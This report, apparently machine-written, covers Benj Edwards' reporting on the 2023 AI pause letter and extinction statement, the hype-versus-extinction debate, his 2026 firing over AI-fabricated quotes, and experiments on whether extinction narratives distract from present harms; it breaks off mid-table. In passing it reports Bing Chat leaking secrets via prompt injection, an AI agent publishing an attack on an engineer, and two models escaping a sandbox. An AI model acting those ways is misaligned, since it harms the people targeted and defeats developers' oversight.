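# Benj Edwards' reporting on the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

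## Benj Edwards and his public views on AI claims

Benj Edwards is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the website Ars Technica from 2022 until early 2026. He started the site's AI beat the year that the image generator DALL-E 2 and the chatbot ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass audience, and he later became its senior AI reporter. In 2023 he reported on two public warnings about AI. In March, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter called for a halt of at least six months to the training of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, a single sentence that calls reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority. This report leaves open how Edwards framed those two articles and whom he quoted in them, but his general views on AI are easier to trace.

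Before covering AI, Edwards wrote mostly about the history of computers and video games, for magazines such as PCWorld, Fast Company and The Atlantic and on Vintage Computing and Gaming, a blog he has run since 2005. He says he coined the term "cultural singularity" in 2020, in connection with AI-generated fakes that could disrupt the historical record.

### Existential risk, present harms and AI hype

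An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A disaster that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify, because the damage would not be permanent. People who think AI poses such a risk usually have in mind future systems that humans could not control, or that someone could use to make a weapon of mass destruction.

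Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. Edwards reported a small, clear case in August 2023. A new law required an Iowa school district to remove library books that described or depicted a sex act, and the district asked ChatGPT which books did. In *17 posts tagged “benj-edwards”*, the software developer Simon Willison recalls telling Edwards that a model can hardly give a useful answer about a book if it has not seen the full text.

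AI hype covers claims, hopeful or alarming, that overstate what AI systems can do or will soon do. Hopeful hype is familiar from company announcements. In June 2024 Edwards wrote about the Zoom chief executive's idea that AI "digital twins" could attend meetings in people's place. Willison, interviewed for the article, called this "pure AI science fiction thinking". Alarming hype is harder to identify because warnings about extinction mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, and people disagree about whether those warnings are overstated.

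Much of the dispute over AI risk is about whether to focus on future or present harms. The description of Because Language's *A.I. Hype Hosedown*, a podcast episode with the linguist Emily Bender, presents the task as less about avoiding "hostile robot takeovers" than about fighting misinformation. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* relays a related criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and takes a special interest in existential threats. Critics object that the movement puts the distant future ahead of people suffering now. The distraction argument adds the causal claim that talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from present harms. People who believe in both kinds of danger can still accept or reject that claim.

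### Bing Chat as a "superhuman liar"

Willison, who created the data tool Datasette and was often interviewed by Edwards, has quoted Edwards on his blog since February 2023. The earliest quotation is also the angriest. On 7 February, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. On 10 February, Edwards reported that the chatbot had revealed secret information after a prompt injection attack, in which someone writes text that overrides a developer's instructions to a model. On 14 February, he described its erratic behaviour when a user gave it an Ars Technica article. By 17 February, he was the subject of a Futurism article headlined "Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist".

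On 16 February, Edwards posted two sentences on Twitter, which he later deleted. Willison (2024) places them in the timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat*. Edwards called it "deeply unethical" to lend a trillion-dollar company's authority to "a superhuman liar", or to suggest that people could rely on the accuracy of its answers. He also called it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had human-like feelings.

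Both charges are against the people who built and sold the product. Microsoft had put a system that makes things up in a place where people look up facts, under a name many of them trusted. The word "superhuman" probably refers to how fluently the chatbot produced falsehoods, since the rest of the sentence is about accuracy, though out of context it could be read as an early hint of the fears behind the extinction statement. Edwards was objecting to hype and to a harm he thought was already happening.

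### Why chatbots make things up

In April 2023 Edwards published "Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up", a long explanation of the fault he had been angry about. In the passage that Willison quotes, Edwards writes that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually continues "Mary had a" with "little lamb", probably because its training data contains thousands of copies of the nursery rhyme's line. If the text is "In the hospital, Mary had a", GPT-3 instead continues with something like "baby" or "series of tests".

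The example shows the basics of how a language model works. Given a run of words w₁ to wₙ₋₁, the model estimates a probability for every candidate next word, P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). The software picks a likely candidate, adds it to the text and repeats the step. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be parts of words.) More context shifts the probabilities, as the hospital does in the example about Mary. If someone asks for the biography of an obscure scientist, the training data contains many biographies but perhaps nothing about this person. The likeliest continuation therefore has the form of a biography, with a birthplace, a university and a prize, all of which may be wrong. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes the general point that nothing in the process chatbots use checks whether the text is true.

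That account is right about the basic procedure but incomplete for later models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that internal circuits in the company's model Claude make it decline questions by default, and that other activity switches these circuits off when the model has enough information. Some false answers arise when that activity switches the circuits off by mistake, for instance when Claude recognises a name but has little information about the person.

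In the article, Edwards argued for calling a language model's production of false but plausible text "confabulation" instead of "hallucination", the usual word. The term comes from psychiatry, where it describes a person who fills a gap in memory with a falsehood and believes it. It fits the mechanism better than "hallucination" because the model is filling a gap, not perceiving something false. It also avoids the suggestion of intent in "liar", the word Edwards had used seven weeks earlier.

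Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, recommended Edwards' article as "excellent" but defended the blunter word "lie". (He had helped review the article before publication, so his praise is not independent.) He agreed with Edwards that these models have no intentions and that believing them is dangerous. However, he thought warning new users was more urgent than precise wording. He argued that "ChatGPT will lie to you" immediately teaches them not to trust the answers, and that "confabulation" is itself a term for something human minds do.

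### Benchmarks, Chatbot Arena and "intelligence without agency"

By July 2024 Edwards was writing about a different kind of claim, the test scores that companies publish with each new model. He wrote that these benchmarks "aren't necessarily scientifically sound" and don't convey what using a model is like. He preferred what he called "vibemarking" on sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a ranking, and in March 2024 Edwards had reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 passed GPT-4 on it.

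Edwards' preference also has problems. Willison (2025) quoted a speaker from Meta in May of that year, who objected that tests like the Arena are often skewed towards uses that differ from what ordinary people do in the company's product. Meta had an interest in saying so, but the objection has some force. Edwards' own work on confabulation also suggests that a voter who cannot check an answer may well prefer the confident false one. His criticism of benchmarks is sounder than his remedy. Both concern how to measure a model already on sale, and someone who doubts a score may still think the model very capable or not capable at all.

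Edwards was not sceptical about everything. In another remark that month, he suggested that language models could help people carry ideas from one field to another and speed up discovery. He added that he expected humans to make the breakthroughs, with the models translating material that people supply.

In August 2025, Edwards wrote that language models are "intelligence without agency". He called this *vox sine persona*, Latin for "voice without person", and described "a voice emanating from no one at all". The same month, Ars Technica ran his article "The personhood trap", whose subtitle states that AI assistants have no fixed personalities, "just patterns of output guided by humans". His denial that there is anyone in a chatbot to have feelings continues his second complaint of February 2023, that a company had let people imagine its chatbot had them.

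The blogger John Clements, in *Posts tagged LLM*, thought the article rested on a mistake about people. He wrote that Edwards had fallen for a "cartesian illusion", the belief that people have a "knower" inside them behind the mechanism that produces their words. If people have no such knower either, its absence in a language model does not distinguish the model from people as Edwards wanted. Clements softened his post after readers corrected him, and his objection does not refute Edwards' point that a chatbot's apparent character depends heavily on the instructions and training people give it.

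Of the four main remarks, this one comes closest to the argument over existential risk. Edwards does not say in the quotation that a system without agency could not cause a catastrophe, though a reader might infer it, because many accounts of AI catastrophe involve systems that pursue goals against human wishes. The inference does not easily follow, since software can pursue a goal through many steps without being a person, and someone who uses a model to design a weapon supplies the intention.

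### His position on extinction risk

These remarks concern how existing systems work, how companies present them and how users misread them. Edwards does not state a view in them on whether AI could cause human extinction, and his known interviews do not provide one either. The announced subject of Looks Like New's December 2023 interview, *What is the new language of AI?*, was the search for new words to describe developments in AI. In November 2024, Edwards and Willison held a public conversation about the Bing Chat episode. The points Willison listed afterwards include prompt injection and models' tendency to flatter their users, but not extinction.

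The available interviews, posts and quotations therefore do not document Edwards' position on extinction risk, and it cannot be inferred from his criticism of hype. A reporter can think that Microsoft oversold a chatbot in 2023 and also fear what its successors might do. Several of the people who warn most loudly about future systems have also complained about the careless release of present ones. The largest danger Edwards is on record as naming is the "cultural singularity", which concerns forged evidence about the past.

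### The retraction of February 2026

Edwards' time at Ars Technica ended over fabricated quotations, the kind of fault he had spent years explaining. On 13 February 2026 the site published an article by him and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor, about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected a code change from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent had then apparently published an attack on Shambaugh by name. The article attributed to Shambaugh words that he had not written. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces one of the fabricated quotations, a warning that AI agents can research people and publish narratives about them "online at scale". Shambaugh wrote that the quotations "never existed", in a passage that PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* repeats.

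Ars Technica took the article down two days after publication, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, replaced it with an apology. 404 Media broke the news in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Fisher confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication a "serious failure of our standards". According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, he added that the staff had "reviewed recent work" without finding further problems, and that this appeared to be an isolated incident.

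Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar chatbot for quotations, and that it had invented some when it could not open the page. Edwards gave a different account on the social network Bluesky. He wrote that he had been working while ill and had tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract verbatim passages from Shambaugh's post for an outline. The tool refused because the post discussed harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and mistook a paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. He did not check it against the original.

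By this account, the chatbot was given the right text but returned wording that was not in it, so the decisive failure was the missing check. Edwards took "full responsibility", said that Orland had "no role in this error" and maintained that the two of them had written the article's text themselves. He also acknowledged the irony of an AI reporter "being tripped up by AI hallucination".

On 27 February the site's creative director, Aurich Lawson, announced that the review was complete and promised readers a guide to the newsroom's use of AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists an Ars Technica article titled "Our newsroom AI policy" among its reports on the case. By 28 February Edwards' biography on the site was in the past tense. Maggie Harrison Dupré then reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that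 the company had dismissed him, and Roush (2026) relayed the news to trade readers on 3 March in *Ars Technica fires reporter for AI-fabricated quotes*. Ars Technica declined to discuss personnel decisions, and Edwards told Dupré that he could not comment.

The affair is poor evidence about Edwards' work in 2023. He once published quotations without checking them against their source, so a reader may reasonably want to check others, but this does not show that he did the same three years earlier. Fisher's review does not clear him for that period either, because it covered only recent work. Quotations from the pause letter and the extinction statement are easy to check, because both organisations published their texts. Willison, whom Edwards regularly interviewed, also provides a little evidence that Edwards quoted him accurately. In July and November 2023, Willison copied onto his own blog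 the words that Edwards had just attributed to him, and raised no objection.

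## The March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

Edwards covered the pause letter for Ars Technica in March 2023, under the headline "Fearing 'loss of control,' AI critics call for 6-month pause in AI development". The phrase "loss of control" also appears in the letter. No known independent account describes the article in any detail.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The letter is dated 22 March, but the Future of Life Institute kept it under embargo, and someone shared it on social media before the institute was ready. By 29 March it was international news and had more than 1,100 signatures.

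### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop only the training of more powerful systems. They could go on selling, studying and improving the ones they had. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

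During the six months, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, to ensure that new systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and nobody in 2023 knew how to meet it for a large language model. The institute also wanted lasting changes, including new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks on synthetic media and public money for safety research.

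The letter presents the risks as questions: should people let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation? The last two are about existential risk. The letter does not explain how such a loss of control would happen, but its footnotes cite works that do, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

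The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, as did Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI built image generators, and a few researchers at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although pranksters briefly added the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, found that the list still included "John Wick", the name of a film assassin, with massage therapist as his occupation. The institute tightened its checks and counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May.

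### Computing power as a threshold

A ban on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" requires a way to identify them. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter neither defined power nor explained how anyone would verify a pause. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) proposed measuring power by the total computation used in a training run. A pause could apply to every run above some threshold, though the institute did not suggest a number.

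Engineers estimate C, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model, with the rule C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3 × 10²³ operations.

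The measure suits a pause because a laboratory chooses N and D before training but finds out what the model can do only later. If the pause limited ability instead, a company might learn that it had broken the rule only after it had built the forbidden model. Inspectors can also check computation, at least roughly, because a very large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks.

Training computation is still a crude measure. OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not say exactly where the threshold was. Better methods also let developers get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes less useful. Meyer (2023) reported in April that Altman thought the era of "these giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models "in other ways". If he was right, a threshold would have missed much of the progress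 it was meant to slow. But Altman had not given up on scale. By August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he expected OpenAI to spend trillions on data centres, though partly to serve ChatGPT's users.

Governments adopted the measure anyway because they had no better one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk.

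### Hype, science fiction and the companies' interests

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote on Twitter that the letter "further fuels AI hype" and would probably benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. He and Sayash Kapoor made the full case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, labour and safety were real problems, but thought the institute had focused on a speculative version of each.

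On misinformation, they argued that getting people to see propaganda had always been harder than writing it. They worried more about users who trust a model's mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. On labour, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who earned less than two dollars an hour filtering toxic content for ChatGPT. Their safety example was an attacker hijacking an AI assistant to leak someone's data. Edwards had reported a prompt injection attack on Bing Chat the month before.

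They argue that warnings about extremely powerful AI benefit its makers by portraying them as "creators of otherworldly tools", which advertises the product. Fear of misuse, they say, also gives companies an excuse for secrecy, and OpenAI had cited that fear to explain why it revealed so little about GPT-4. The point about secrecy is stronger, but the institute was also asking for outside audits and legal liability, which companies seldom welcome.

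Kapoor and Narayanan also thought containment could not work, since language models were cheap and getting cheaper, and a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. This would be a good objection to a ban on language models, but it has less force against a halt to the largest training runs, which only a handful of companies could afford.

The Future of Life Institute responded to the charge of hype by saying it assumed human-level AI was possible and might come sooner than many expected. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it added, but the consequences would be profound if they were right. It called present harms such as discrimination and misinformation "deeply concerning" and listed regulations it had supported to deal with them. This answers the suggestion that the institute did not care about those harms, but it does not settle whether the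 letter distracted from them or whether the companies gained from it.

Timnit Gebru objected partly to a footnote in the letter. The first work the institute cited for its claim about the risks of "human-competitive intelligence" was "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that she had written with the linguist Emily Bender and others. In a post that NDTV quoted, she complained that the letter cited the paper while claiming "the opposite of what we say". "Stochastic Parrots" supports the claim that large models carry serious risks but not the idea that they have human-competitive intelligence, and the institute should have separated the two claims.

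Gebru also objected that the letter amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of today's problems. In a joint statement, she, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized its "fearmongering and AI hype". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* also quotes the four agreeing with several of the recommendations, some of which, including watermarks, they had proposed in 2021. They differed with the institute mainly over where to place responsibility. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy automated systems, and calls for transparency, accountability and protection for workers.

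The charge of science fiction has held up less well than the other criticisms. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, a testing environment built to keep them isolated. The incident involved systems acting outside the limits their developers had set, though it was nowhere near a loss of control over civilisation.

### Too vague for Altman, too modest for Yudkowsky

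Altman responded on 13 April, by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023), he agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". An earlier draft of the letter claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman denied this and said the company would not start "for some time". His more substantial point, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, was that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 whose safety issues the letter "totally left out".

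Altman was an interested party, but on this he agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan, who also expected new risks to come from connecting existing models to other software. A pause in training would not have stopped that work. His denial also suggests that six months without larger training runs might have set OpenAI back little. The institute had come closest to answering the complaint about vagueness two weeks earlier, when it proposed a computation threshold but gave no number.

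Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the pause "a terrible idea" because AI was already helping people in education and health care, and because only governments, which did not understand the technology, could enforce a halt. The institute responded to the related worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in Time magazine that the letter asked for too little and that only an indefinite, worldwide halt would be enough. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long. "We are not going to bridge that gap in six months," he wrote. He also expected no second chance, because he believed that a failure on the first attempt would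 kill everyone.

Nate Soares, the executive director of Yudkowsky's organisation, signed the letter anyway. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the necessary work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that a pause would build the political will for it. That is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that the problem needs decades.

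### Why people signed

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else saw the text only when asked to sign it. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), therefore asked some of the earliest signatories what they had meant by signing. For *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, mostly in late April and early May.

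Almost none of these signatories had expected a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. They signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to say so in public. Some hoped to give cautious companies cover for slowing down. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner believed this had worked, though he admitted it was impossible to know. Others wanted to influence regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not.

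Many of their worries were ones that Gebru or Narayanan might have raised, such as misinformation, job losses, fraud and users' attachment to chatbots. A minority feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size" and obvious sampling bias. Only about a quarter of the people they wrote to contributed, and the interviews followed weeks of public criticism, which may have led some signatories to play down their agreement with the text. The study cannot show what tens of thousands of signatories believed, but it does show that signing the letter was poor evidence that someone believed in existential risk.

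### Three reports from the same week

Jeremy Kahn's report for Fortune opens with Musk and Wozniak, then goes through the letter's demands one by one and notes what they leave undefined. Kahn added Ng, Bender, Narayanan and a spokesperson for Anthropic in an update the same day, so the critics come at the end. The report covers the proposal more fully than the argument over it.

Hendrix, writing for Tech Policy Press, introduces the institute in his first sentence as a nonprofit that Musk funded and advised. (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, a Reuters article, originally called the Musk Foundation the institute's primary donor and was corrected to say it was a major one.) Hendrix also discusses the letter alongside existing efforts at regulation in Washington, Brussels and London. He interviewed Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House's Blueprint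 for an AI Bill of Rights, who liked the idea of a pause but wanted it to cover systems already in use. People tend to overlook that option when they debate only whether to stop or continue.

Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* focuses on the beliefs of the letter's backers, linking many of them to longtermism, the view that protecting the lives of future people is a moral priority. It relies on two critics, Bender and the philosopher Émile Torres. It also says some backers fear "sentient AI systems" like those in *The Terminator*. The letter does mention "digital minds", but the institute had written in 2022 that the danger was AI's competence, not its consciousness. The signatories' motives also varied, which makes them hard to explain by one philosophy.

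The three reports differ so much in emphasis that none of them is a guide to what Edwards wrote.

### What followed

No pause took place, and no government imposed a moratorium. On the letter's first anniversary, the institute observed that companies had instead invested vast sums in training even larger systems. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, almost two years after a six-month pause would have ended.

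The public was more receptive to the idea than the companies were. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of respondents supported the six-month pause. It also reports that twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks from AI in November 2023, and that eleven countries and the European Union agreed the following May to form a network of AI safety institutes. The letter probably helped put the subject on governments' agendas, as many of its signatories had hoped, but it is hard to tell how much because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were attracting attention on their own.

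In July 2026, after the reported sandbox escape, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed another open letter. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, attributes the letter's success partly to careful drafting. It called for preparations to slow down rather than an immediate halt, and people could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Vardi had signed the 2023 letter to make much the same point, even though he disagreed with it almost line by line.

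## The May 2023 extinction statement and the executives who signed it

On 30 May 2023, Ars Technica published Edwards' article "OpenAI execs warn of 'risk of extinction' from artificial intelligence in new open letter". The headline leads with OpenAI's executives, although more than 350 people had signed the extinction statement. This is weak evidence of how Edwards himself framed the story, because editors often write headlines and no independent description of the article's text is available.

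Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement, though none of them had signed the pause letter two months earlier. They agreed in the 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

### Why one sentence

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of another long letter. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. That had been difficult with the pause letter, which some people signed despite disagreeing with most of it.

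The sentence was broad enough for people with very different views to sign, from someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a hundred and worries mainly about terrorists using a model to design a pathogen. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out the drawback of this breadth: the signatories did not specify the risks, their severity, a remedy or who should be responsible for one.

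The statement's brevity also made it easy for companies to endorse. The pause letter would have stopped their largest training runs, whereas the extinction statement required nothing of them. By signing it, the three executives publicly called extinction a serious risk, which some industry leaders had until then done only in private. Their signatures are therefore not evidence that any of them would accept a particular limit on his company.

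### Candour and self-interest

IT Brew (2023) focused its report on how odd it was for entrepreneurs to warn that their own products could wipe out the human race. Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the tobacco and energy industries as examples in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and by comparison the warning looks candid. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) Many signatories also had no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had announced at the start of May that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how that affected the company.

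Kapoor and Narayanan had argued against the pause letter that such warnings advertise the product, and the same argument supports reading the extinction statement as marketing. A warning can also help a company influence the rules it will have to follow. Altman had often called for regulation that spring, but as DW recalled, he had threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's proposed AI law before partly withdrawing the threat. He may have thought it a bad law, but an executive who supports regulation in general while resisting the law under discussion can expect suspicion.

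An executive can sincerely believe a warning that is also good for business, so a commercial benefit does not prove insincerity. The executive's motive also does not determine whether the danger is real. It matters more for deciding how far to trust the remedy the executive proposes.

### How the press reported it

Other outlets also led with the industry. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, began his New York Times report with a group of leaders warning about technology "they were building". Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, introduced the statement as "yet another warning" from industry professionals and immediately turned to the March letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) instead emphasizes scientists, crediting "Top AI Scientists" in its headline and listing Hinton and Yoshua Bengio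 ahead of Altman and Hassabis. Edwards' headline is similar to the other press coverage but narrower, since it names only OpenAI.

In his newsletter that week, Zvi Mowshowitz praised CNN and the New York Times for putting extinction first in their coverage, and was glad that nobody laughed this time when a reporter raised the question at the White House. He thinks the danger is real and wants the public to hear about it, so he judged the coverage by its emphasis. Coverage could meet that standard and still give readers little help in deciding whether to believe the signatories.

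The statement came at the end of six months in which news coverage of AI had already taken on a more alarmed tone. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They ran the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI through a program that labels "semantic frames", which are types of situation and the roles in them. For instance, in a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, the frame is a warning, the artists are the speaker and the use of the images is the topic.

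The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Warnings tripled as a share of all frames. Two of the researchers also independently coded 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period, for whether AI was the source of the danger or had some other role, such as a defence against it. One coder identified AI as the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other did so in 31% and 67.5%.

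Much of that increase came from specific, present-day abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. Vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the sentences, depending on the coder. Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most of what people can, stayed at about 1.9% of the total, so the growing alarm was not mainly about superintelligence.

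The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so they provide almost no evidence about its effect. Ars Technica is not among the 18 sites. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have established what caused the change.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics soon argued that the statement drew attention away from the harms AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial's advice that summer to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Timnit Gebru also objected that some of those warning about AI had put billions of dollars into the companies building it.

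The argument has three premises: attention is limited, talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms, and AI companies gain from the shift. The claim of distraction doesn't depend on the third premise, but that premise explains why a company might welcome the distraction.

Hendrycks rejected the choice, listing systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the "important and urgent risks from AI" and saying that "societies can manage multiple risks at once". Governments do, for example, regulate both food hygiene and nuclear power. But his reply shows only that a society can address both kinds of danger, while the critics complained that this one was failing to do so.

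A single newspaper page or a legislature's calendar has limited room, but attention to a subject is less limited when its total coverage is growing. In the study of news language, the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The shares above imply that articles with danger-related frames rose from about 50 a month to about 380, which left room for more reporting on almost every kind of AI risk.

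*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if the field defined itself as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems. Projects on present harms would automatically lose priority, and politicians seeking advice on AI safety would consult a narrower set of experts. The definition itself would then draw attention away from present harms, regardless of what the public thought.

Governments noticed the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". That November he hosted the AI summit at Bletchley Park, which Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge emphasised existential risk. They defend that emphasis by comparing the summit to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. The comparison is reasonable, though it depends on accepting that one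 meeting cannot cover everything.

Elsewhere they find little sign that politicians neglected present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Google searches and funding for AI ethics held steady or grew. These examples refute the claim that politicians stopped dealing with present harms. But the argument depends on how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, which the examples cannot show.

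*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The paper adds that neither side of this dispute adequately describes what AI may do to people in the global South.

Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused this growth. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed caused the fear. They also think it would be risky for a company to frighten the public on purpose, since worried legislators might regulate it sooner.

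However, a company can gain in less obvious ways. *What Is AI Safety?* warns of "safety-washing", in which developers talk about the safety of future systems while resisting effective rules for present ones. Altman's dispute with the European Union looks something like this, although one case does not establish a pattern.

### Testing distraction on 10,800 people

The second premise is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

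The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions, on either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. The control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

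The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1, and by 0.25 in Study 3. If they also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with adjusted P values in brackets. A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four could appear to be supported by chance alone.

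| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
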